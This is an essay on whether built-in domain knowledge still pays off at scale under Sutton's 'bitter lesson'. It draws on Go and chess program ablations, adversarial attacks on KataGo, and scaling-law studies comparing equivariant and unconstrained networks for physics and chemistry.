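Marcus argues that if a small set of built-in parts is enough for one class of problems, it may be enough for similar problems, but this becomes less certain as the problems become less similar. Go and chess have fixed rules, no hidden information and a clear winner, so success at them is weaker evidence about problems without those features. Marcus proposes ten things that AI might need from the start, among them representations of objects, causality and sets. In a 2017 debate, the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun replied that none of them had to be innate. Marcus notes that LeCun's own 1989 work on convolution had started from the opposite premise, that good generalisation usually requires prior knowledge about the task. Marcus admits that nobody had searched systematically for built-in knowledge that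 helps across many kinds of problem, so the case for his list of ten is much weaker than the case against the blank slate.

### Known symmetries and scarce data

Physicists have a better claim to an exception, because some of what they know is exact. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer, who says that some problems in lattice field theory are close to hopeless for ordinary deep learning but become workable with symmetries built in. Lattice field theory models the behavior of quantum fields on a grid of points. Cranmer tentatively suggests that a network without the symmetries might need exponentially more data and compute.

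Some arithmetic makes this plausible. In many of these theories, a symmetry transformation can act on each grid point independently. With only two choices per point, a 10 by 10 grid has 2^100 combinations, or about 10^30, and all of them leave the physics unchanged. Data augmentation could show a network only a tiny fraction of them. The network might still infer the rule from a sample, but augmentation is clearly a much poorer substitute here than it is for molecular rotations.

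Danilo Rezende of DeepMind, whom Nielsen also quotes, concluded from such cases that the bitter lesson applies more where domain knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. This seems about right, and it answers Sutton's remark about endless complexity. The ways people think about objects may well be too complex to write down, but the rotational symmetry of an isolated molecule can be written as one short equation, and no future discovery about molecules is likely to overturn it.

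Max Welling, who developed equivariant networks with Taco Cohen and other colleagues, puts more stress on the amount of data. In Latent Space's *Searching the Space of All Possible Materials*, an interview from 2026, Welling describes the choice as a trade-off between data and inductive bias. With a small dataset, a correct bias makes up for missing examples. With a large one, showing the network rotated copies can sometimes work better than constraining it, because the constraints can make good weights harder to find. And if the bias is slightly wrong, it puts a ceiling on performance. In the scaling formula, a ceiling on performance is a constant added to the error:

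error = E + F / C^γ

With E at 0.05, no amount of compute brings the error below 5%. So Welling, a leading advocate of building symmetry into models, accepts much of the lesson.

Data are usually scarce in Welling's own field, the search for new materials. A Go program can play millions of games because the rules give it a perfect model of its world that takes very little computation to run, whereas a chemist has to run experiments. Welling thinks of an experiment as a computation that nature performs, very fast but "a bit hard to program", since someone has to set up bulky equipment. His company, CuspAI, therefore uses a model of the world to narrow down the candidates before running experiments. A generative network proposes materials, a series of simulations discards the bad ones, starting with the tests that need the least computation, and only a few candidates go to the laboratory. Cheaper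 computation helps with most of these steps, but it doesn't remove the need for new measurements.

Known physics can still help in parts of nature that people have never explored, because rotation is a symmetry even for molecules no chemist has imagined. But it doesn't help with frameworks that no human could discover.

### Are language models an example of the lesson?

Sutton isn't convinced that large language models vindicate the lesson, though many people cite them as its greatest success. These models learn mainly by predicting the next word of human text, and they improve with scale. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (Patel's *Richard Sutton*), Sutton said they are "clearly a way of using massive computation" but also a way of putting in a lot of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, in which case language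 models would be the knowledge-based method that lost.

Sutton reasons that text records what people said, so a model that imitates it has no goal and no way to find out whether it was right, while an agent that acts and observes the consequences has both. Patel objected that labs already start with language models and then train them by reinforcement learning, on tasks such as mathematics problems. Sutton conceded that nothing in principle rules out starting from human knowledge, but said that in practice it has always turned out badly because people get locked into that approach. This is another historical generalisation, and the complaint about goals doesn't really fit models that have been through this later training. Sutton's better reply is that mathematics is a special case because its rules are known, whereas the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned.

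By 2026 Sutton's verdict was more balanced. He told Sequoia Capital that language models are both a positive and a negative example, because they made enormous scaling possible but the internet is finite and the world is far bigger. Sutton doesn't think synthetic data, meaning training examples generated by a program, solves this, because people write the program and any simulation is tiny compared with the world. When the interviewer pointed to self-driving companies that train mainly in simulation, Sutton's co-founder Khurram Javed replied that engineers have to keep correcting the simulator against reality. Javed would let the agent learn its own simulator and correct it.

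The blog post on the human knowledge loophole offers a similar diagnosis with a different argument. Sutton's 2019 essay is about knowledge that researchers build into their systems, and it barely covers knowledge that comes from the training data. Game data take almost no effort to produce and are uniform in quality. Text, however, has to be written by someone, and its quality depends on why they wrote it. Scaling up therefore increased the dependence on human knowledge. Unlike Sutton, the post's author thinks this dependence is permanent wherever human knowledge is part of what a system has to model.

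Sutton has also challenged the idea that general networks will learn whatever a domain needs. Sutton told Patel that gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights step by step to reduce its error, will find a solution to the problems in the data, but that nothing in it favours solutions that carry over well to new cases. When networks do generalise well, Sutton said, it is because researchers tried different things until they found a representation that worked. Patel pointed to language models' success at Olympiad mathematics, and Sutton answered that nobody really knows what information those models had beforehand. Patel then said that coding models keep getting better at choosing good designs among many possible ones. Sutton replied that nothing in the algorithms causes this, and that people keep adjusting the models until they find something that works. Neither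 had an experiment to settle the question, and Sutton's claim is probably too strong, but it is striking that Sutton, who wrote "The Bitter Lesson", gives researchers the credit for good representations. Sutton still proposes a general remedy, which is better algorithms that let agents form their own abstractions. In the same interview, Sutton called the lesson an empirical observation about 70 years of history that need not hold for the next 70.

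"The general route" is therefore an ambiguous name for language models. Their architecture is general, since a transformer contains little that is specific to language, but their knowledge comes largely from people. Human knowledge is a great advantage for a general reasoner, which has to connect its judgements with everything else people have written about. In unfamiliar domains, though, relying on it is a drawback, because human text is organised around concepts people already have. To get beyond those concepts, a language model needs another source of correction, such as a proof checker, a running program or a laboratory.

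By contrast, the transformer that learns to predict forces between atoms from raw coordinates trains on energies and forces rather than on what chemists wrote about them, so it could in principle pick up regularities that no chemist has named. But those numbers usually come from quantum-mechanical calculations, which people designed, so by Sutton's strict standard they are synthetic data too.

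## How much human knowledge did Go and chess programs need?

Go and chess are a more direct test, because programmers have removed human knowledge from strong programs one piece at a time and published the results. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. A player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Strong players judge territory and the safety of groups largely by eye, so Go is a good game for studying intuition.

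### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

Early versions of AlphaGo began by training on thousands of human amateur and professional games (Google DeepMind, 2017). One network learned to predict the human moves and then improved by playing against itself, and another learned to predict the winner. People also chose which features of the position to give the networks as inputs. The tree search judged positions partly by playing them out quickly to the end. One of these versions, AlphaGo Lee, beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016.

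AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games, the hand-made features and the quick playouts. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that it started from random weights and received only the stones' current positions and those from the last few moves. It also dropped a rule, standard in all earlier programs, against filling in the safe empty points inside one's own group. Its designers kept the rules of Go, a scoring method, an input shaped like the board, and the board's rotations and reflections. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which also dropped these symmetries so that one design could play Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

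| Program | Human games | Hand-made features and playouts | Board symmetries | Elo in Go, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee | yes | yes | yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | yes | yes | yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | no | no | yes | 5,185 |
| AlphaZero | no | no | no | beat a briefly trained AlphaGo Zero 60–40 |

AlphaGo Master is the most useful comparison for AlphaGo Zero because it had the same network architecture, learning algorithm and search algorithm, but started from human games and kept the hand-made features and playouts. Master beat top professionals 60–0 online, then lost to AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11. At this scale, the human knowledge was unnecessary and may have done harm, though the match doesn't show which part of it was responsible.

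In a second experiment, the same team trained a copy of AlphaGo Zero's network only to predict expert moves. The copy was stronger at first and was always better at predicting professional moves, but the self-taught program beat it within 24 hours of training. This suggests that learning from human games helped early on but limited how strong the network could become, as one would expect if its target is human play.

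People still put design effort into these programs, but they drew on their knowledge of how to train networks. Using a residual network, a type of convolutional network borrowed from image recognition, added more than 600 Elo points. Merging the two networks into one with two heads added about 600 more. Neither change encodes anything about Go, and each gain is larger than the 327 points between AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero.

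AlphaZero, which did not use the symmetry of the Go board, beat the version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. AlphaGo Zero's designers had used rotations and reflections to turn each position into eight training examples. AlphaZero may have made up for the missing copies with more games, since it trained on 21 million and its opponent on 4.9 million. The match shows that a Go program can do without knowledge of symmetry if it has enough data, but not that the knowledge was worthless.

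The assumptions built into convolution fit chess less well than Go, partly because a queen can cross the board in one move. AlphaZero nevertheless won 28 games against the 2016 champion program Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none. Its designers also tried encoding moves in two ways, either grouped by direction and distance or as a plain list. Both reached almost the same final strength, though training was slightly slower with the plain list.

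What made all this possible was a loop between intuition and search. The network's two heads output move probabilities p and a predicted result v, and the tree search turns these into better probabilities, π. When the game ends with result z, training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result. The second penalises move probabilities that differ from those of the search, and the third, scaled by a constant c, keeps the weights small. The improved network then guides a stronger search, which provides better training targets. AlphaZero therefore learns its intuition from search. The search works only because programmers supplied the exact rules, which are by far the most valuable human knowledge left in the system.

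AlphaZero's training method is general, but each network it produces specializes in one game. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning in games, points out that a network trained on shogi can't play Go well.

### How good is a single pass?

Most of the famous results measure search as well as intuition, but a few sources also report ratings for the networks without search. The ratings below are comparable only within a row.

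| Program | One pass | With search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | 5,185 with 5 seconds per move |
| KataGo, 2022 network (Go) | about 2,738 | about 4,500 with 512 visits per move |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 1,777 | 2,470 with 400 simulations per move |

Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network came within 90 Elo points of AlphaGo Fan, the 2015 program that used search and 176 graphics processors to beat the European champion Fan Hui. That is remarkable for a single pass through the network, but it is professional rather than superhuman strength.

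In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) estimated how well the network in KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays without search. They compared it with other programs of known strength and concluded that it played like a weak professional. If the estimate is right, it would win about one or two games in a thousand against the best human player of the time, who was rated 3,845. The calculation involves several extrapolations, but a rougher check on a Go server, where bots with a nearly identical network play people, also put it around the level of Europe's top 100 players.

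Even in Go, where machine intuition is most celebrated, the published evidence suggests that a network's single-pass judgement is weaker than that of the best humans, although the comparison is biased against the network, as it is in chess. Very little search closes the gap. Wang and colleagues put the superhuman threshold at around 128 visits per move, and a later study put it at 64 for a newer network. Examining 64 positions carefully is laborious for a person but takes a computer only a moment. In practice, this hardly differs from superhuman intuition, but it doesn't meet the one-pass requirement.

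### What KataGo's hand-made parts were worth

KataGo also provides the best measurement of how much hand design helps, because its developer removed parts of the program separately and retrained it each time. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2020) added several improvements to AlphaZero's method, some general and some specific to Go. KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, with about one-fiftieth of the computation.

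Each shortened run lasted about two days. The last column shows how many times as long training took to reach the same strength without the part.

| Part removed | Kind | Elo | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (main run) | – | 1,329 | 1.00 |
| Ownership and score targets | Go-specific | 1,139 | 1.65 |
| Global pooling | general | 1,153 | 1.60 |
| Go-specific features and optimisations | Go-specific | 1,168 | 1.55 |
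| Varying the amount of search | general | 1,242 | 1.37 |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | general | 1,255 | 1.30 |
| Forced playouts and target pruning | general | 1,276 | 1.25 |

The Go-specific features are closest to a hand-designed module, while the optimisations are two small changes that finish games sooner. The features include the number of empty points next to each group, areas that are safe even if their owner passes forever, and ladders, which are chases in which one player threatens capture on every move, sometimes across the whole board. Human beginners learn ladders early, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training. Checking whether a ladder works requires following the chase to its end, so KataGo runs a small hand-coded search and gives the network the result. Part of the factor of 1.55 therefore probably comes from this extra calculation rather than from a better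 description of the board.

The ownership and score targets work like the auxiliary heads in Braun's chess network. During training, the Go network also predicts who will own each point at the end and the winning margin. If a program loses because it misjudged one corner, the result alone doesn't show which judgement was wrong, but the ownership target does. As a general rule, Wu suggests training a network to predict smaller results as well when they add up to the final one. In Go this requires only the scoring rules, and a chemist could do the same without knowing the best way for the network to represent a molecule.

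Global pooling is more general. It summarises each feature over the whole board and passes the summary back to every point, because each output of a convolutional layer depends only on nearby points. Varying the amount of search, with deep searches on a quarter of the moves and quick ones on the rest, lets the program finish more games and gives the value head more results to learn from. Forced playouts make the search try some unlikely moves, and before the network learns from the search, pruning removes the tries that found nothing useful.

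The four general improvements multiply to a factor of about 3.6 and the two Go-specific ones to about 2.6, for a total of 9.1. The Go-specific knowledge was clearly useful, and Wu concludes that AlphaZero's success without such features is "far from obsoleting them". But the features alone add little compared with the growth of computing power. Their factor of 1.55 equals about eleven months of that growth at the 18-month doubling time that Sutton uses.

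Wu warns that the factors are approximate and that several of the techniques were still gaining in value when the short runs ended. Tests at a single budget also can't show whether the features lower the prefactor or change the exponent. AlphaGo Zero learned ladders without these features, which is the best reason to expect their value to fade. Knowledge of Go had also never been enough without a strong learner. The earlier program NeuroGo trained by self-play with an architecture built around connections, territory and the safety of groups, but it only reached a weak amateur level.

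### Whose judgement did the chess transformer learn?

Chess programs used hand-made evaluation for much longer than Go programs. The 2016 version of Stockfish described each position s with a list of features φ(s) and scored it as

v(s) = φ(s)·w

where w is a list of weights. The features included the value of the pieces, pawn structure, the safety of the king and having both bishops. People chose the features, and the developers set the weights partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning. The formula was accurate only in quiet positions, so a separate search had to resolve captures first. Stockfish made up for its crude judgement by examining 70 million positions per second, against AlphaZero's 80,000.

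Stockfish has since replaced the formula with a small neural network. The network is highly specialised for speed. A move changes only a few of its inputs, so the program can update the earlier calculation without starting again. In the tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran, Stockfish 16 with 1.5 seconds per position had a rating of 2,935, which was 77 points higher than Leela's with 400 simulations. The strongest chess program therefore need not have the best intuition, because a program that evaluates positions less accurately can win if it is much faster.

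By contrast, the searchless transformer that Ruoss and colleagues trained has almost no chess-specific structure. It has 270 million parameters and reads the position as a string of 77 characters. Its training data, however, contain a great deal of chess knowledge. The researchers took 10 million human games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16 evaluate every legal move in every position, spending 50 milliseconds on each move. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations and would have taken a single processor about 24 years.

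The transformer's high blitz rating against people is weak evidence for learning without human knowledge. According to Ruoss and colleagues, the network inside Stockfish 16 learned from the evaluations of an earlier Stockfish, which used human heuristics. Those heuristics passed through two rounds of training before they reached the transformer. It is hard to say how much of them survived, because the search added a lot of information at each step. Stockfish also helped during play. When the transformer's top five moves all looked certain to win, the transformer tended to switch between winning plans without finishing the game, so the researchers let Stockfish choose among those moves.

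The distilled transformer was also weaker than its teacher. It rated 2,299 in the tournament, while the Stockfish setting that labelled its data rated 2,711. Ruoss and colleagues think training of this kind is unlikely to produce a network much better than its teacher. If so, distillation can compress a superhuman program into intuition only after someone has built that program.

In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), Leela developers Monroe and Chalmers trained a transformer of 243 million parameters on 500 million games that an earlier Leela network had played against itself. Choosing each move in a single forward pass, it reached a rating of 2,347, slightly above the DeepMind transformer's, and it solved the same share of puzzles with one-thirtieth of the computation. They conclude that domain-specific design can largely replace scale.

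DeepMind's transformer uses thirty times as much computation mostly because it makes a separate pass for each legal move, which Monroe and Chalmers estimate at about 20 per position. Per pass, it uses only about 1.7 times as much as Monroe and Chalmers's network. When their network also evaluates each legal move, its rating of 2,385 is still higher than DeepMind's, but the difference in computation is much smaller. The two systems also learned from different data, so even this advantage may not come from the architecture.

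A controlled experiment with a smaller network is more informative. The researchers changed only how the network represents the relation between squares and measured how often it predicted the move that the training data favoured. With a separate code for each square, accuracy was 57.44%. With a learned adjustment for each horizontal and vertical distance, it was 58.23%. The best method, at 59.27%, adds learned vectors to the queries, keys and values:

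e_ij = (q_i + a_ij)·(k_j + b_ij) / √d

Here a_ij and b_ij are learned vectors for the pair of squares i and j, and the rest is the ordinary attention score. The total gain of 1.83 percentage points is slightly more than the 1.5 points that doubling the model's size would bring.

Whether this supports hand design depends on what counts as knowledge. Someone had to notice that ordinary position codes suit chess badly, but the vectors contain no information about how bishops or knights move. They make the geometry of chess easy to learn by removing the poor assumption that nearby squares matter most, and the network still has to learn which squares are related. After training, most of the attention heads in the large network followed the moves of particular pieces. One always attended to the opponent's queen, and another linked squares of the same colour.

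### Knowledge that people did not have

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences, which Go players have refined over centuries, and then came to prefer variations that no professional had known. This matters to an argument about superior minds, because learned representations would add little to it if they only recovered what players already knew. But the discoveries came from the network and the search together, so they show superhuman knowledge of the game without showing that the network can supply it in one pass, without search.

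In one tournament game, Leela had a losing position but built a fortress, a defensive setup that the opponent can't break down. Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and still evaluated the game as lost for Leela. In a single pass, Monroe and Chalmers's Leela transformer gave a draw a 76% chance and put 93% of its probability on the only move that held the draw. In another game, the network's top move trapped a rook behind a pawn. When the researchers deleted the pawn, making the trap impossible, the move's probability fell from 37% to under 5%, so the network was responding to the trap itself. The researchers chose these positions because they were striking, and they describe the network's understanding as closer to a human's than to a conventional engine's. The examples are therefore clearer evidence that the network's representation can beat hand-made evaluation plus search than that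 it can beat a grandmaster's representation.

Lisa Schut and colleagues at DeepMind looked for concepts beyond human chess in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). They searched AlphaZero's internal numbers for directions that separate the lines of play it chooses from inferior ones. They kept the directions that another network could learn from examples and that didn't resemble patterns from human games. Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts and studied AlphaZero's choices. All four did better on a new set of positions than they had on the first.

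This is the most direct evidence that a learned representation can contain knowledge that experts lack. But the study had only four players, and some of their improvement may have come from getting used to the kind of position. Answers counted as correct if they agreed with AlphaZero, which is reasonable because it is a much stronger player, but agreement doesn't prove that each concept is sound. The selection also favoured concepts that can be taught, so the study can't show whether AlphaZero has others that people could never learn.

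### A shape that amateurs can see

The same kind of training can leave weaknesses that a beginner doesn't have. Wang and colleagues trained an adversary program solely to beat KataGo, by letting it play against a fixed copy of KataGo and query that copy's network. This took 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary plays so badly that human amateurs beat it, yet it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

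The adversary wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo usually predicts victory with over 99% confidence until shortly before it loses the ring, often until the move before. An amateur would see the danger and connect or escape in time. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a top KataGo bot online. The researcher also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

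KataGo loses to the adversary less often when it searches more, but it still lost 72% of 50 games when it examined 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on powerful home hardware. KataGo's developers then started a small fraction of its training games from hand-written ring positions. The original adversary stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against the retrained program at 4,096 visits per move.

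Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They trained new adversaries against later KataGo networks, whose training had included many more ring positions, and against a version that had gone through nine rounds of attack and defence. They also built a Go program with a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network, because convolution's focus on neighbouring points might have explained the failure to recognise a large ring.

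| Program under attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo in May 2024, trained on ring positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made the attacks harder, but none stopped them. The transformer was a weaker player than KataGo, so its 78% doesn't mean that transformers are more vulnerable, but it does show that the gap can appear without convolution's built-in bias. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never explore the positions it misjudges. If they are right, dropping human games had a hidden drawback. Self-play freed AlphaGo Zero from the limits of human play, but it also restricted the program's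 experience to positions it tends to reach.

Missing experience can't be the whole explanation, however, because the defended programs saw many ring positions. They learned to handle those but still lost to rings that were a slightly different size or had different stones inside, changes that barely matter to a person. The networks apparently learned something narrower than the single concept people seem to apply to all these cases. This supports Sutton's complaint that nothing in gradient descent favours solutions that carry over to new cases. A superhuman rating therefore shows that a program's judgement is better than a human's in the positions it usually meets, but the program can still lack a concept that most amateurs have.

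Hand-made knowledge did not reliably protect KataGo from adversaries either. KataGo already had its Go-specific features when the first attack succeeded. Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary that exploits superko, the rule against repeating an earlier board position. It won 91% of games at 512 visits, even though one of KataGo's hand-made inputs marks the moves that superko forbids. Wang and colleagues also tried adding a fixed rule. When KataGo played without search, an early adversary had tricked it into passing too soon, so they prohibited it from passing while a pass could still affect the result. That adversary then lost all 1,000 games. But in some standoffs, whoever moves first loses stones, so the right move is to pass. Another adversary learned to set up such standoffs, and it beat KataGo with the rule but lost to KataGo without it.

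## Does the advantage of built-in symmetry survive scale?

Wu's tests on KataGo measured how much hand-made knowledge helped at one training budget, but not whether the advantage would last as budgets grew. Rotational symmetry is a better test case because it is exact for an isolated molecule, designers can build it into a network or leave it out, and two groups of researchers have fitted scaling laws to both kinds of network. One group found a roughly constant advantage for built-in symmetry, and the other found an advantage that grows with scale, though both worked with budgets far below those of the largest models.

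### Why symmetry saves data

Suppose a learner has to predict the temperature at each point of a round plate, and the temperature depends only on the distance from the centre. A learner with this symmetry built in considers only functions of distance, a much smaller set than the functions of distance and angle that a general learner has to consider. Each measurement also gives it the temperature on a whole circle of points, the rotated copies of the one measured.

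Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, turned the first of these ideas into a theorem about linear models. Any function is the sum of a symmetric part and a remainder that averages to zero over all the transformations. If the true relation is symmetric, any nonzero remainder in the learned function is error, and noise in the data produces such a remainder when the learner has no built-in symmetry.

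The theorem compares the ordinary least-squares solution with a symmetric version of it, which comes from averaging over the transformations. The inputs are d independent, normally distributed numbers, the outputs are k numbers, and there are n training examples. The symmetric version then has a lower expected test error, by

σ² · r(n, d) · (dk − m) + B

where σ² is the variance of the noise, dk is the number of free parameters in an unrestricted linear map, and m is the number left in a symmetric one. The factor r equals 1/(n − d − 1) when n is larger than d + 1, and n/(d(d − n − 1)) when n is smaller than d − 1. B is never negative and vanishes once n reaches d.

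Predicting an object's acceleration from the force on it is a small example. Both are three-dimensional vectors, so a linear map from one to the other has nine free parameters. The only linear maps that respect every rotation multiply the vector by a constant, which leaves one parameter. With 14 examples, r is 1/10, and the error above the unavoidable noise is 0.9σ² for the ordinary solution and 0.1σ² for the symmetric one. With 104 examples, the errors are 0.09σ² and 0.01σ². The difference shrinks from 0.8σ² to 0.08σ², but the symmetric solution's error is a ninth of the ordinary one's both times. In terms of scaling laws, the symmetry divides the prefactor by nine and leaves the exponent unchanged.

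Symmetry can also change the exponent, as Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023) proved in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*. Kernel regression predicts the value at a new point from its similarity to the training points, with a penalty on functions that are not smooth. The best achievable error is proportional to

(σ² · V / n)^(s / (s + d/2))

where s measures how smooth the true function is. To find V and d, merge every point with all its transformed copies. V is the volume of the space that remains, and d is its dimension.

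A finite group of transformations reduces the volume but not the dimension. For a function on the surface of a sphere, d is 2, and if s is also 2, the exponent is 2/3. If the function stays the same under each of the 12 rotations that map a tetrahedron onto itself, V falls to a twelfth of its size, and 1,000 examples give the same error as 12,000 would without the symmetry. The symmetry lowers the error by a factor of 12^(2/3), or about 5.2, whether there are 1,000 examples or a million.

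Suppose instead that the function stays the same under every rotation about the vertical axis. It then depends only on latitude, so the dimension falls to 1 and the exponent rises from 0.67 to 0.8. In this case the advantage grows with the amount of data.

The gain from symmetry approaches the full factor of 12 only as the number of examples grows. *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021) proves this for a closely related setting, where the limit is the size of the group. With few examples, a learner can fit only simple functions, and symmetry excludes a smaller share of those.

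Both theorems assume that the true relation has the symmetry. Neither covers the deep networks people use in practice, although some very wide networks behave like kernel methods. They also leave open whether an ordinary network could make up the difference with more compute or with rotated copies of its data, so researchers have had to test that by experiment.

### Colliding objects: a roughly constant advantage

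Brehmer and colleagues ran their experiment on simulated collisions. Each scene contains between 3 and 10 rigid objects, and small triangles describe their surfaces, about 5,500 per scene on average. The network receives the positions at two moments and predicts the positions at the next. The equivariant network was the Geometric Algebra Transformer, and the plain one was the transformer baseline described earlier, which already treats objects as rigid. The training budgets ran from 10^16 to 10^19 FLOPs (floating-point operations, such as a single addition or multiplication), and at each budget the researchers tried several combinations of model size and training length. The best achievable losses, measured as the mean squared error of the positions, were

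plain: 1.03 / C^0.268

equivariant: 0.14 / C^0.236

The equivariant network had roughly half the plain network's error at every budget. The plain network had a slightly larger exponent, but the 95% confidence intervals (0.213 to 0.284 for the plain network, 0.212 to 0.267 for the equivariant one) overlap almost completely, so the study gives no good reason to think that either improves faster.

Half the error is worth a lot of compute. If the equivariant network has a budget of C, setting the two losses equal gives the budget C′ that the plain network needs to match it:

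C′ = (7.36 · C^0.236)^(1/0.268)

At 10^16 FLOPs, the plain network needs about 21 times as much compute as the network with built-in symmetry, and at 10^19 about 9 times as much. If this decline continued, the plain network would catch up at around 10^27 FLOPs, which is a hundred million times the largest budget in the study and about a hundred times what the largest language models used at the time. But the confidence intervals are so wide that it could catch up at almost any budget, or might never do so.

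These ratios use nominal FLOPs, which the researchers calculated from model size and training length. Two models with the same nominal FLOPs could differ in actual training time by up to a factor of ten. The equivariant network tended to be slow because it performs many small operations that leave a graphics processor partly idle. If it took ten times as long for the same nominal FLOPs, its advantage would shrink from a factor of 21 to about 2 at the smallest budget and vanish at the largest. Brehmer and colleagues think better code could recover some of the lost speed, which seems likely, since programmers have spent far more effort optimising ordinary transformers.

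In those runs the data were practically unlimited. The researchers also fixed compute at 10^18 FLOPs and reduced the number of different scenes, so that the networks saw each one repeatedly. The equivariant network's lead became much larger, as the theorems would suggest. But when the researchers randomly transformed the scenes before each pass, for example by rotating them, the plain network became as data-efficient as the equivariant one, provided it made thousands of passes. Augmentation did not narrow the compute gap, because randomly rotating a scene adds no information when every scene is already new.

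Brehmer and colleagues acknowledge that architectures designed specifically for collisions perform better than both transformers on this task. They left those out of the scaling tests because they wanted general-purpose architectures, so it remains unclear whether the specialised designs would keep their lead at larger scales.

### Forces on atoms: a growing advantage

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found a much stronger effect in a chemistry task. Their networks take the elements and positions of a molecule's atoms and predict its energy and the force on each atom, which would otherwise require a slow quantum-mechanical calculation. The training set contained 34 million molecules averaging about 27 atoms each, and in the main experiments each network trained on any given molecule at most once.

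All four networks work by message passing. In each layer, every atom collects information from the atoms within a fixed distance and updates its own vector. The networks differ in the geometry their messages carry. The unconstrained network receives the raw direction and distance from one atom to another and can process them in any way. EGNN carries arrows alongside ordinary numbers and combines them so that rotating the atoms rotates the arrows with them and leaves the numbers unchanged. GemNet-OC uses distances, angles and the twist along a chain of four atoms, all of which stay the same under rotation. eSEN carries tensors, which can describe finer patterns around an atom. A tensor of order ℓ has 2ℓ + 1 components, so order 0 is a single number, order 1 is an arrow, and order 4 has nine components.

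| Network | Geometry it carries | Compute exponent | Compute needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | raw directions and distances | 0.142 | 132 times |
| EGNN | arrows | 0.173 | 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | distances, angles, twists | 0.255 | 15 times |
| eSEN | tensors up to order 4 | 0.403 | 5.6 times |

The last column is 2^(1/γ), where γ is the exponent. According to the fitted curves, eSEN's error is 24% lower than the unconstrained network's at 10^15 FLOPs and 77% lower at 10^17. The confidence intervals are narrow. The networks ranked in the same order when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured hours of training on identical processors instead of FLOPs, so slow hardware performance doesn't cancel the advantage for this task. The gap between eSEN and the unconstrained network persisted on a more varied set of 4 million molecules that included metal complexes and biomolecules.

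Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also tried to teach the unconstrained network the symmetry without changing its architecture, for example by adding a symmetry loss, which trained the network to give the correctly rotated answer for five randomly rotated copies of each molecule. The network used its data slightly better, but each training step took six times the compute, and the exponent did not change. By their estimate of the shift, the error was about 29% higher at the same compute budget.

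Augmentation was more useful when data were scarce. When the unconstrained network trained on 1% of the molecules for 100 passes, it eventually overfitted and its scaling law broke down. Randomly rotating the training molecules restored the law, with the same exponent of about 0.14, as if each pass had brought new molecules. But eSEN's much larger exponent also held under the same conditions, so the gap kept growing. Averaging the unconstrained network's predictions over rotated copies at test time helped only a little, and the benefit levelled off by about 32 copies.

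This is good evidence that a network can't match one with built-in symmetry just by learning the symmetry from rotated data. But the experiments were small, because each run had to fit on a single graphics processor. The largest unconstrained network had 79 million parameters and the largest eSEN only 3.7 million, so we can't tell from this study whether eSEN's steep curve continues in networks a hundred times larger.

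The study also lacks a useful comparison with a plain transformer, the competitor that matters most for the bitter lesson. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tried one on raw coordinates, but its error stopped falling almost immediately. Other researchers have successfully trained an unmodified transformer on atomic coordinates, so the failure probably came more from the training set-up than from the architecture. Even the unconstrained network has built-in structure. It uses only nearby atoms, and it receives relative positions, so shifting the whole molecule doesn't affect its output. It performed worse when the researchers removed the second property. The exponent of 0.142 therefore belongs to a partly hand-designed network without rotational symmetry, and a large general transformer might do better or worse.

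### Why the two studies disagree

A compute budget pays for a larger model, longer training or both, so the compute exponent depends on how much each of these helps. If the error falls as 1/N^α with the number of parameters N and as 1/D^β with the amount of training data D, the best split of the budget gives

γ = αβ / (α + β)

| Study and network | α (model size) | β (training data) | γ (compute) |
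|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions, plain | 0.909 | 0.379 | 0.268 |
| Collisions, equivariant | 0.348 | 0.734 | 0.236 |
| Forces, unconstrained | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.146 |
| Forces, eSEN | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.392 |

(The force exponents in the last column differ slightly from the earlier ones because they come from this formula and not from a direct fit. Exponents are comparable only within a study, since the two studies define error differently.)

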